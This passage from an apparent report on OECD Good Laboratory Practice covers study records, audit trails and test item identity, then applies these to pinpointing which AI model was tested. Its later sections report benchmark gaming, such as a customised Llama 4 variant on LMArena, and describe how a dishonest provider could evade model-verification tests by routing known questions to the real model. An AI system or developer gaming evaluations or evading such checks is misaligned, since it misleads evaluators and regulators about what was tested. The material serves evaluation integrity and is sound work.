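Under the 1981 Council Decision, the duty to accept foreign data applies only to studies that follow both the Test Guidelines, which define the method, and GLP, which governs how the study is conducted. OECD describes this principle as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". The additive's maker could have its 90-day study done in Belgium and also submit it in Canada, so no laboratory would have to kill another 80 rats to answer the same question.

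The obligation to accept a study for assessment is limited. Canadian officials could not reject the study just because a Belgian laboratory did it. But they could read the liver results differently from their European colleagues, require a two-year study if Canadian law called for one, or refuse to approve the additive. Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) therefore prevents the most repeat testing where countries require the same studies. Where their data requirements differ, the company still has to do the additional work.

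The obligation also depends on how well the laboratory's home country inspects its laboratories. Countries need only accept data from places whose monitoring programme OECD has evaluated successfully, and only for the types of product that the programme covers. OECD's undated list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*, includes food additives in the entry for Belgium but not in the one for Canada. According to that list, Canada would have to accept a food additive study from a Belgian laboratory, but Belgium would not have to accept the same study from a Canadian one. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg belong to OECD but appear on the list without a successful evaluation. They must accept other countries' data but cannot insist that others accept theirs.

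Countries outside OECD have been able to join the system since 1997. According to OECD, a country first becomes a provisional adherent. It must then accept data from OECD members and full adherents, though they can still refuse its data. Meanwhile, it sets up a programme for inspecting its laboratories, attends meetings of OECD's working group on GLP and observes evaluations in other countries. Three experts then visit to examine the programme. If the working group is satisfied with their report, the OECD Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and obligations as a member.

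Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have completed the process. Argentina's adherence still covered only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides when the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) came out. Adherence considerably benefits a country with a growing testing industry, because foreign companies can use its laboratories knowing that regulators elsewhere have to consider the results.

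Regulators may also consider data from outside the OECD system. The UK's medicines regulator still expects studies to follow the OECD framework, but it may consider other safety findings for particular clinical trials, according to EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications* (2026). The OECD has also published guidance on using academic research, which rarely follows Test Guidelines. Karolinska Institutet's *New OECD Guidance Document supports use of research data in regulatory assessments* (2025) explains that regulators often leave such research out of their decisions because of gaps in reliability and reporting. A company that relies on academic research has no guarantee that a foreign agency will accept it.

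All of this depends on agreement about the tests, which evaluators of AI models do not yet have. Governments could promise to accept each other's rat studies because they had first agreed on what a rat study should include.

### When the carrier goes unmeasured

Test Guidelines and GLP sometimes set different requirements for the same work. Laboratories often have to dissolve or suspend a test item in a carrier, called a vehicle, such as water or corn oil before giving it to the animals. Suppose a laboratory prepares a suspension that should contain 10 milligrams of a chemical per millilitre of oil and gives each rat 5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, for an intended dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram. If much of the chemical sinks and the oil above it contains only 6 milligrams per millilitre, rats dosed from the top of the flask get 30 milligrams per kilogram. A report that found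 no harm at 50 would then be wrong about the dose, even if the staff had weighed every rat correctly.

A laboratory can detect this by measuring the concentration at several depths and again after the mixture has stood for a while. No. 408 requires the report to give the concentration achieved and the stability and evenness of the mixture. Some other Test Guidelines do not require these measurements, so a laboratory could follow one of them exactly without ever analysing the mixture.

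A study cannot claim full compliance with GLP if the laboratory prepares a test item in a carrier and nobody has determined the mixture's concentration, evenness and stability. OECD stated in October 2022 that this is a departure from GLP, whatever the Test Guideline says. The study director has to report it in the compliance statement and assess how it affects the validity of the study. For a clear solution of a stable chemical, made up fresh each morning, the director might have a good argument that the dose was right. The argument would be much weaker for a suspension that had stood overnight.

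The OECD makes some allowance for field trials, because workers usually mix a pesticide with water on the spot before spraying crops, and sending samples to a laboratory is often impractical. They do not have to measure the mixture in every residue trial, but they must record the volume of each component, when they mixed the components and when they finished spraying. The study director still needs to know that the method of preparation is sound, perhaps from the sponsor's data or the product label, and the final report should identify the source.

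GLP may not concern only conduct, since in this case it leads a laboratory to make a measurement that the agreed scientific method leaves out. Without that measurement, nobody can show what dose the animals received. The 1981 Decision obliges countries to accept data produced "in accordance with" GLP but does not say how serious a departure must be before they may refuse. A regulator who receives the corn oil study with the gap declared therefore has to judge whether the study director's explanation is good enough.

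## The record of a study, from plan to archive

In a rat study, the laboratory opens a file before the animals arrive. If nobody measures the dose in the corn oil, the study director's explanation goes into that file. The file should let a stranger reconstruct the study years later without asking the people who did the work. This is usually called traceability, meaning that someone can follow each result in the report back to the original observation.

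### The study plan

The study director signs and dates the study plan before work starts, and quality assurance staff check that it contains everything OECD requires. Some countries also require signatures from the laboratory's management and the sponsor. For the 90-day feeding study, the plan would identify the additive, sponsor, laboratory and study director, state its purpose, name Test Guideline No. 408 as the method and propose dates for the experimental work. It would explain why the laboratory chose this kind of rat and give the strain, supplier, number, sex, age and weight range. It would also set out the doses, how the rats receive them, each measurement and its frequency, the statistical methods and the records the laboratory will keep.

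The plan need not describe every technique in full. FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981), a digest of the agency's replies to laboratories over two years, allows the plan to refer to a written procedure or a published paper for the details of a chemical analysis.

Because the plan is written before the results are known, a reader can compare what the laboratory meant to do with what it reported. If the plan calls for thyroid hormone tests and the report has none, someone has to explain the omission. Choosing a new statistical test after a disappointing result would also mean changing the plan. FDA's *Reporting of nonclinical laboratory study results* (2002), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a final report to include the plan's objectives and procedures and any changes to them.

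The master schedule, a list of the studies at a test facility, makes it harder for a laboratory to hide an unwelcome study by never writing the report. FDA expects a study to appear on the schedule from the day management approves the study plan until the study director signs the final report. If a laboratory stops a study early, OECD requires an amendment to the plan that explains why, and the laboratory should update the schedule. Some monitoring authorities also expect a summary of what the study had found by then.

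### Standard operating procedures

The plan may require staff to weigh each rat once a week. An SOP describes how to do this, for example which balance to use and how to check it first. Without one, two technicians might weigh rats differently for 90 days, and the difference could look like an effect of the additive.

The laboratory's management approves each SOP and every revision. The study director cannot change an SOP, presumably because other directors' studies use it too. Staff must have the current version where they work. FDA declined to say how detailed an SOP should be, but suggested checking whether trained staff can understand and follow it. OECD's list of subjects for SOPs includes the handling of animals found dying or dead, which IBT's technicians had dealt with by writing "TBD/TDA". The laboratory keeps all past versions on file so that an auditor can find the instructions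 that applied on any day.

### Raw data

The person who makes an observation records it directly and promptly, then signs or initials the entry and dates it. FDA does not require a second signature or a bound notebook. A technician may copy figures into a notebook afterwards, but FDA discourages this because copying can introduce errors. The laboratory must also keep the first version.

Whether a piece of paper counts as raw data depends on what somebody wrote on it. A rat's cage card that gives only the animal, cage and study numbers is not raw data. But if a technician notes on the card that the rat is limping, FDA requires the laboratory to keep all the cards. When an assistant dissects the rats and a pathologist summarises the findings, both the assistant's sheets and the pathologist's signed report are raw data. A computer printout of figures typed in from laboratory sheets is not raw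 data, because the sheets are the original record.

Staff also have to record routine tasks such as identifying the animals or withholding food before a blood test. A blank space could mean that a technician did the task but did not record it, or that nobody did it.

### A corrected body weight

Suppose that a technician with the initials J.M. weighs the high-dose males on 14 April 2026, in the sixth week of the feeding study. The balance shows 312.4 grams for rat 47, but J.M. writes 321.4 and notices the mistake while the rat is still on the balance. She may not erase the figure or rewrite the page. She draws a single line through it and writes the right weight next to it, so that the sheet looks like this:

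| Rat | First entry | Corrected entry | Reason | Initials and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 305.8 g | | | J.M., 14 April 2026 |
| 47 | 321.4 g (one line through it, still legible) | 312.4 g | Digits transposed; balance still reads 312.4 | J.M., 14 April 2026 |
| 48 | 309.1 g | | | J.M., 14 April 2026 |

A change to a study record must not obscure the original entry, and it must have a reason, a date and a signature or other identification, under the FDA rule in FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*. OECD's requirements are almost the same.

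Other people can judge whether the reason is plausible because the old value is still legible. Here the two numbers contain the same digits in a different order, which fits J.M.'s explanation. If the first entry had been 298.0, the explanation would be obviously false. An auditor might also be suspicious of a page with many corrections that all moved the high-dose weights closer to the controls', even if each had a reason beside it.

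If J.M. had noticed a day later, she could not have recovered the figure by reweighing the rat, because a young rat's weight changes daily. A printed slip from the balance would show the original weight. Without one, the study director would have to decide whether to use the value, and explain why.

Months later, the final report gives an average of 309.4 grams for the ten high-dose males in week six. To check this, an auditor starts with the report's data for individual animals, where rat 47 weighs 312.4 grams. The ten weights add up to 3,094.0 grams, which gives the reported average. The auditor then uses the study number and the date to find J.M.'s sheet, which shows the crossed-out figure and the reason for the correction. With the crossed-out figure, the average would have been 310.3 grams, so the auditor knows the statistician used the corrected value.

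If the sheet identifies the balance, the auditor can then check the maintenance records to see when staff last calibrated it, where appropriate against weights traceable to a national or international standard. FDA has not set a calibration frequency, but in 1981 it told laboratories to calibrate balances often enough to ensure valid data. If the balance failed its next check, every weight recorded since the last successful check would be in doubt. J.M.'s training record shows whether she had learned the procedure. These records cannot prove that the display read 312.4 unless the balance printed or stored the reading.

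### Amendments and deviations

OECD distinguishes intended changes to the study plan, called amendments, from unintended departures, called deviations. If the study director decides in week six to add a blood test, the director must justify, sign and date the amendment, which stays with the plan. Failing to weigh the rats because the balance has broken is a deviation. Someone must describe and explain it, and the director must acknowledge it and assess its effect on the study. The note stays with the raw data. Staff must also document departures from an SOP.

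In its 1981 answers, FDA instead bases the requirement on whether the change lasts. A one-time change, such as taking one set of samples a day late, has to be recorded only in the raw data and the final report. A lasting change needs an amendment to the plan, though the study director may write it afterwards, as soon as possible. This allowance is sensible because laboratory animals can fall ill outside working hours. But it weakens the plan as a safeguard against hindsight, because a late amendment may describe a decision prompted by the first results. A reader can detect this only by comparing the date of the amendment with the dates of the data.

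If staff discover a deviation only after the study is over, they include it in the final report and the study records. If a long study has no recorded deviations, staff may not be writing them down.

### The final report and later changes to it

The final report describes the materials and methods, presents the results with the calculations and statistics, discusses them, and states where the laboratory will store the records. Scientists who contributed a part, such as the pathologist, sign their own reports. The laboratory must describe every circumstance that may have affected the quality of the data. Quality assurance lists its inspections in a separate statement.

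The study director signs the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data and to state how far the study complied with GLP. OECD prescribes no wording for this statement, but the statement must make clear which parts of the study followed the Principles and which did not. Someone could still put a director's name on a report without consent, as IBT did with Philip Smith's name, but inspectors now know to ask the named director about it.

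FDA regards the report as official once the study director has signed it, and only changes after that need a formal amendment. Monsanto objected to the words "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft, so no amendment would have recorded the objection. OECD has partly closed this gap for microscope slides. When a second pathologist reviews them during a study, the laboratory must keep the letters and emails about any disagreement that could affect the conclusions.

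On 10 August 2026, OECD published a fuller answer about amendments to reports. An amendment must contain the original passage and the new one, a justification, the study director's signature, the director's statement on whether the changes comply with GLP, and a signed quality assurance statement. If the director has left the laboratory, a newly appointed director signs, and the amendment must record the change of director. A regulator's request for more detail about the methods may also require a formal amendment if the missing information is substantial.

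The laboratory sends the amendment to the sponsor, who is supposed to submit it to the regulators. A sponsor might be slow to pass on a correction that makes its product look worse. If a regulator requested the audit that led to the correction, the OECD wants someone to inform the regulator directly, so that it can ask the sponsor for the amendment. In other cases, regulators rely more on the sponsor's good faith.

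### Electronic records

In 1981 FDA was already telling laboratories that only authorised people should be able to enter data into a computer, that nobody should be able to delete an entry, and that staff should change an entry only through a dated amendment that gave the reason. The OECD Principles now require computer systems to keep a full audit trail, a log that preserves the original data and shows who changed them and when. If J.M. had typed 321.4 into a computer, the audit trail would have preserved the original entry, as the line through the figure does on paper.

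OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016), the main guidance on such systems, requires the laboratory to validate each system for its purpose, normally before anyone uses it in a study. How much validation a system needs depends on the risk. A standalone balance may need little more than calibration and maintenance, while software that manages a whole laboratory's samples and results needs extensive testing. The guidance also rules out uncontrolled spreadsheets for data entry.

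Access rights should match people's duties. Nobody who works on a study should be able to change the audit trail's settings, and an analyst should not administer the system that holds their own results. To sign electronically, a person must at least re-enter a password, because pressing a key while logged in does not count as a signature.

Chromatography, a common way to measure a chemical in blood or feed, shows why these rules matter. The instrument separates the substances in a sample and draws each one as a peak, and the area under the peak gives the amount. Software usually decides where the peak begins and ends, but an analyst can move the limits by hand, which changes the result. This is justified when the software has misread a peak. But an analyst could also do it to make a failed run pass, or could repeat the run until the answer looked right and report only the last one. A printout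 of the final result would look normal in either case, so the auditor has to search the system for earlier versions and unreported runs.

OECD's *GLP Data Integrity* (2021) extends this approach to all records, paper or electronic, and asks laboratories to focus their controls on the data with the greatest risk and importance. For GLP in the United Kingdom, it takes precedence over the medicines regulator's own guidance, MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018). It uses the acronym ALCOA, for data that are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. BfR's *Integrität von GLP-Daten* (2023), a translation by the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, warns that measures to protect data integrity cannot guarantee the data's scientific quality.

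OECD's other new answer of August 2026 concerns relational databases, which store information in linked tables. One table might list each rat's dose group and another its weights, linked by the rat's number. If a faulty link put rat 47 in the control group, the averages for two groups would be wrong even though every weight was correct, and an auditor who looked only for altered weights would miss the error. OECD therefore wants laboratories to control the links and the table definitions, and to show how data move through the system. Laboratories must be able to reconstruct each processing step between the raw data and a reported figure, and to archive the database's contents.

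*Status of Data Integrity (DI) Implementation at GLP Facilities in Various Countries* (2026), a survey by the Japan Society of Quality Assurance, suggests that in practice laboratories often have audit trails on only some of their instruments. This was the most common answer among 63 responses from North America, Europe and Asia, one of which represented dozens of Chinese laboratories. Most laboratories with such gaps had no plans to replace the equipment. Many cited the cost. Others used hospital scanners not designed for regulated studies, or saw no need for an audit trail on a centrifuge. They often relied on a paper log instead, which can work for a simple instrument but depends on staff to write everything down.

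Quality assurance staff usually check a sample of an audit trail, because some are very long. One British survey respondent described following a single run or sample through the system. A German respondent had not yet checked any audit trails, and a Korean one worried that auditors knew too little about the instruments to investigate them fully. Both problems would limit what an audit trail can reveal, but the survey is too small and informal to show how common they are.

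OECD's published answers have no entry on artificial intelligence, even after the August additions. Laboratories might want to use it to read tissue slides, for example, because OECD has accepted digital images of slides in GLP studies since 2020. The 2016 guidance applies to any computerised system that generates, calculates or assesses data for a regulator, which seems to include such a tool. The laboratory would then have to validate the tool and know its configuration at every point in the study, which would be difficult if the supplier updated the AI model without notice. DARQA's *GLP*, a list of news and events from a Dutch association of quality assurance staff, includes a 2026 meeting on AI in practice.

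### The archive

When the study ends, the director has to make sure that the plan, raw data, final report, specimens and a sample of the test item go into the archive. The archive also holds records that belong to no single study, such as training files, calibration records and old SOPs. A named person manages it, only people authorised by management may enter, and staff record everything that goes in or out. If the laboratory closes without a successor, its archive passes to the sponsors.

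OECD lets national authorities set the length of storage and does not expect them to agree, because their laws and the products they regulate differ. FDA's regulation generally uses the shortest of several periods, such as two years after FDA approves the product or five years after the company submits the study. EPA's pesticide rule uses the longest, so a company must keep a study's records for as long as it holds a registration that depends on the study. In the Japanese survey, more than half of respondents said that contract laboratories kept storing the electronic data after a study. One American respondent described charging the sponsor for storage after three years.

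Specimens take up more room than paper, and many of them decay. FDA lets laboratories discard them once their quality is too poor for a meaningful re-examination, even if the normal retention period has not ended. EPA had to consider the question when a company asked about the 782 petri dishes and 362 slides left from three tests for genetic mutations. The company had submitted the reports in July 1988. By January 1991 the agency had told it only that the data had passed a format check, and the company was still storing everything.

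EPA replied that the company did not have to wait for the agency to approve the reports or inspect the laboratory before discarding specimens. Dull (1991) informed EPA's inspectors in *Interpretation of the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Regulation* that a laboratory may throw specimens away once its quality assurance unit has determined that this will not harm the integrity of the study. Laboratories therefore did not have to store old dishes indefinitely, but their own staff could decide when to discard material that an outside inspector might have wanted to examine. Once the dishes were gone, an inspector could compare the report with the written counts but could not repeat the counts.

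A laboratory may lose the means to read its electronic files. OECD requires it to keep the old software if nothing else can open the data. Laboratories in the Japanese survey kept obsolete computers running offline, recreated the old system on a newer machine, or moved the data to current software. Some Chinese laboratories reported printing the files and treating the printouts as the originals. OECD allows printouts to serve as raw data if they include the associated information and any relevant changes. However, nobody can move the limits of a peak on a printed chromatogram to see how the result would have differed.

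## Establishing exactly what was tested, from chemical batches to AI models

GLP requires the laboratory to establish what it is testing, because even a complete record of a feeding study would be worthless if the rats had eaten the wrong chemical. OECD calls this characterisation of the test item, and the main guidance on it is OECD's *Management, Characterisation and Use of Test Items* (2018).

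### Checking what the sponsor supplies

The sponsor usually knows far more about the additive than the laboratory, and normally sends a certificate of analysis giving the batch number, purity and physical properties such as colour. A batch is a quantity made in one manufacturing cycle, and should be uniform throughout. Two batches can differ, for example in how much leftover solvent they contain, so a laboratory that uses both needs this information for each.

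Under the OECD Principles, the sponsor and the laboratory must agree on how to verify the identity of the material the sponsor sends. When the additive arrives, staff compare the label with the certificate and check that the colour and consistency match. If it is sensitive to heat, they may also read a temperature logger packed with it or look for remaining dry ice. They can analyse a sample too, but OECD lets the laboratory decide how thoroughly to check, and the laboratory must justify that decision. Many chemicals are white powders, so a laboratory that checks only the label and colour is still relying on the sponsor to have sent the right one.

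The OECD expects the laboratory to have enough information to confirm the additive's identity before feeding it to rats. The rest of the characterisation, including how long the additive remains stable, can follow during the study. The final report must state who did the characterisation, and missing information counts as a deviation.

Staff also record how much additive they receive, use and have left. If 10 kilograms arrived and the feed records account for 6, 4 should remain. If 5 remain, some rats may have eaten less than the records show, and the laboratory has to investigate. Some rats at IBT ate the wrong compound, and honest records of this kind could have exposed the mistake.

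Except in short-term studies, the laboratory keeps a sample of each batch, even if the sponsor supplied the product ready to use. Staff should take the sample when the batch arrives or when they first open the container, so that it represents what the animals received. GLP does not control what the company later sells, but if a regulator doubts that the commercial product is the same as the one tested, a chemist can compare it with the retained sample.

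### How purity and mixing change the conclusion

Suppose the study plan calls for daily doses of 50, 150 and 450 milligrams of additive per kilogram of body weight. The rats have liver damage at 450 but not at 150. Regulators commonly set a daily limit for people by dividing the highest harmless dose by 100. Here the limit is 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 90 milligrams for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. If the people who eat the most of the additive would consume 75 milligrams a day, it looks acceptable.

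Suppose the laboratory assumed the batch was pure, when 30% of it was a harmless salt. The middle group got only 105 milligrams of additive per kilogram, so the limit should be 1.05, or 63 milligrams a day for the same person, which the heaviest consumers would exceed. If the laboratory had known the purity beforehand, it could have used 214 milligrams of powder for every 150 of additive. If the other 30% had been toxic, nobody could have told from the livers alone which substance did the damage.

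Uneven mixing can cause the opposite error. A 300-gram rat that eats 22.5 grams of feed a day needs feed with 2,000 milligrams of additive per kilogram to get the middle dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Suppose the batch is pure, but the feed contains 1,200 milligrams per kilogram at the top of the drum and 2,800 at the bottom. The rats' doses would then range from 90 for those fed from the top to 210 for those fed from the bottom. If liver damage begins at 200, half of the middle group could have it, and the laboratory would report that 150 was harmful. The highest harmless dose would drop to 50, and the limit for a 60-kilogram person would drop to 30 milligrams a day.

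Measuring the feed at several depths would reveal the problem, as with the suspension in corn oil. But a chemist who first blended feed from the top and bottom would measure the intended 2,000 milligrams and miss the problem.

### Test items that are harder to identify

Purity is a useful measure for a single chemical, but a plant extract may contain hundreds of substances in proportions that vary with the harvest. The OECD allows the manufacturer to define such a material by its origin and manufacturing process instead of its composition. For an antibody or an enzyme, the laboratory should consider measuring biological activity, since a protein can stop working even when its composition hasn't changed.

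Living test items can change during the study. For a line of cells, the laboratory may need to record how many are alive, how fast they multiply, and the passage number, which is the number of times staff have moved the cells to a fresh culture. OECD warns that identifying stem cells or viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) beyond doubt may take a more complex analysis than identifying a chemical. A modified organism can be the test item in one study and the test system in another. For example, a genetically modified crop is the test item when rats eat it, and bacteria are the test system when a laboratory uses them to see whether a chemical causes mutations.

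Early in development, there may be little information about a test item, but the study director must still be able to show that it is the one the study plan calls for.

### An AI model as the test item

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Unlike a batch of cells, a checkpoint is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly and store without decay. But most people who test a leading commercial model have no access to the file. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back.

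The answers also depend on more than the weights. The developer usually adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. In a test of longer tasks, the model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and limits its spending.

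OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards together as the tested system. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.5 did better on practice computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. A low score may therefore come from a poor harness or a small budget, even if the tester has identified the model's weights exactly.

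The table sets GLP's requirements for a chemical beside rough equivalents for a model.

| What GLP records about an additive | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Name and batch number | Model name and exact checkpoint |
| Composition and purity | Any further training, and the numerical precision of the weights |
| Carrier, and concentration in it | System prompt, tools and harness |
| Dose | Reasoning setting, number of attempts and token budget |
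| Stability during the study | Whether the provider changed anything while the test was running |
| Quantities received and used | A log of every request and response |
| Retained sample | A stored copy of the weights and of the software around them |

Safeguards have no good equivalent in the table. If they are on during a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the result applies to the product that customers use. A test with safeguards off is about what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters. Both are worth testing, but a reader who does not know which the tester chose could draw the wrong conclusion from a reassuring score.

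The model that outsiders test before a release may also differ from the one the public gets, because developers often keep training in the meantime. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025, disclosed that the evaluation group Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said it had since fixed a fault in that version. Apollo's finding was about the snapshot, so somebody had to repeat the tests on the final model to learn whether the behaviour remained.

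### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta promoted its score on LMArena, or Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The Llama 4 entry ranked second, but several testers found that Maverick performed noticeably worse elsewhere.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its answers tended to be longer, with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Neighbouring models often had very similar scores, so the fall in rank makes the difference look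 larger than it was.

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did disclose that the score came from an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, though readers were not told that the result did not apply to the version they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its own policies. In GLP terms, the sponsor labelled its sample more or less correctly but released a different product.

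Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known this firsthand.

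*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the month before the release. LMArena let some developers choose which results to publish, and the best of 27 scores will usually overstate a model's quality even if the variants are equally good. LMArena also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer with its own models on the leaderboard. But they acknowledged this, and the Llama 4 case supports their point about mismatched versions.

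### Changes behind an unchanged name

Even if a tester starts with the right model, the provider can change it later. Customers' software usually reaches a model through an endpoint, an online address that accepts requests for a named model. Providers often offer names tied to a particular version, which suggests the model will stay the same. But few outsiders check whether it does, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

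In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced this in its public changelog, but a researcher whose program still used the old name could easily have missed it. The causes of most of the other changes are unknown.

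Some changes are not intended by the developer. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. That year, rogue employees or bad updates also altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X, in three incidents. The weights may have been the same throughout, so a tester who recorded only the checkpoint would have missed the difference.

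The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. To save money, a host may quantise the weights (store them with less numerical precision). In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 endpoints for four Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers, and some were further from the original than a different model would have been. *KBF* (2026) examined companies that resell access to models and found that 7 of 28 endpoints were statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. Most of the inconsistencies were at endpoints for expensive Claude models.

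*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators first run a few questions and compare the results with published scores. This will reveal a badly misconfigured model but may miss a slightly altered one, just as checking a powder's colour may miss a small change in a chemical batch.

### Hashes, snapshots and stored weights

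A developer can identify a file of weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file would almost certainly change the hash completely. If the developer publishes the hash when testing begins, anyone who later gets access to the file can confirm it is the same one. But the hash does not show that the developer's computers are running that file, and it does not cover the system prompt or harness unless the developer hashes those too. Comparing hashes also does not show how much two models differ, since a trivial change and a complete replacement both produce a new hash.

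A dated snapshot is more convenient, because a tester can request it by name and record that name in the report. But the provider controls what the name refers to, as the Mistral case illustrates. Even an honest provider may update the hardware or software that runs the model, and may eventually withdraw the snapshot, after which outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Retained weights solve that last problem, as a retained sample does for a chemical. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model like Llama 4, but the developer of a closed model would have to keep the weights, or give them to a custodian, and allow later access. Whoever keeps them would also need the old harness, settings and safeguards, and software that can still run the model. Otherwise, even the right weights could produce different results.

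### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Outsiders who cannot inspect a model's weights can compare its answers with those of a known copy, but a mismatch does not prove that the models differ. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to two models through various hosts and to their own copies of those models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with settings that should have removed randomness. Small differences in hardware and software can change one word, which then changes the words that follow.

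Gao and colleagues instead collected many answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference copy. They counted how many tokens two answers had in common at the same positions. If the models are the same, an answer from the endpoint should resemble the reference answers about as much as they resemble each other. The test statistic is the average similarity within one set, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the sets. It should be close to zero for identical models. For example, if two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average and two from different sources share 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

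The tester can judge whether 6 is too large to be chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating after each shuffle. If few of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, the models probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, so a single trial could easily miss one.

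Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect changes over time. They looked for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. Even a tiny change in the weights can make the model always give the same word. Getting the same word three times from one such prompt is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model will do this in a quarter of cases. The researchers therefore used up to five prompts for each endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. In their laboratory trials, the method could often detect a single step of further training. About a fifth of the 131 endpoints they examined yielded no suitable prompts, so the method could not monitor them.

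Some providers also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. These reveal small changes in the model more easily than its text does, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

A dishonest provider can defeat many of these methods by recognising known test questions and sending only those to the real model, or by sending just some of its traffic to a cheaper one. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test devised by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) partly addresses this by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to give.

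Honest providers can also fail these tests, because a different system prompt or sampling setting changes a model's text even when the weights are the same. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares the tools that a model chooses for a task instead of its prose. It caught all 630 substitutions in the trial. But a result that differs from the reference does not show whether the provider was cheating, running the model at lower precision to save money, or using another prompt. The cause may matter less for a safety evaluation, since any of these changes could affect a dangerous capability.

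An outside tester's hardest problem is finding a trustworthy reference to compare a model against. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run a copy. If the model is closed, the developer's own endpoint has to be the reference, so the tester can use it to check resellers but has no independent way to check the developer. Monitoring that endpoint can show that it changed after a certain date, but not that the model available on that date was the one in the developer's safety report.

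A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, could help with this by producing a signed statement of what software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one and found that it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15% with only one. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company running the model. They would also need a hash of the weights that the safety testers used, because the signed statement identifies only the file that is running now.

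## Internal quality assurance and government inspection

A regulator cannot tell from the report on a feeding study whether staff mixed the feed properly or actually weighed the rats, so the laboratory's quality assurance unit inspects the work while the study is running. Government inspectors may also visit, but they examine only a small share of the studies that companies submit.

### Whom the unit answers to

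The current guidance on quality assurance units, OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022), puts their staff directly under the laboratory's management. These staff may not take part in the studies they inspect, be managers of the laboratory, or inspect their own boss or anyone who works under them.

These rules make the quality assurance unit independent of the study but not of the company. Management appoints the unit's staff, decides how many it needs, approves its procedures and checks whether it is effective. The unit sends its reports to management and the study director. This works well if managers want to hear about mistakes. IBT's managers hid an internal audit from the client. If managers did the same today, the unit could do little within the laboratory except refuse to sign its statement.

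A small laboratory does not need a separate quality assurance department. One part-time person can coordinate the inspections, and a scientist may inspect another department's studies if they have no link to her own. In 1984 FDA explained that its rule requires a separation of activities rather than of people, so someone who works on one study may inspect any study in which they have no other role. Two colleagues could therefore inspect each other's work, and each would have a reason to be lenient. Armstead listed confusion about what counts as independent quality assurance among the faults EPA found in the fiscal year to September 2025.

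The quality assurance unit finds faults but does not correct them. Its staff may not change raw data, and approving deviations is not their job. The study director decides how to correct a fault and assesses whether it affects the study's validity. The unit then checks that the director's reply addresses the finding.

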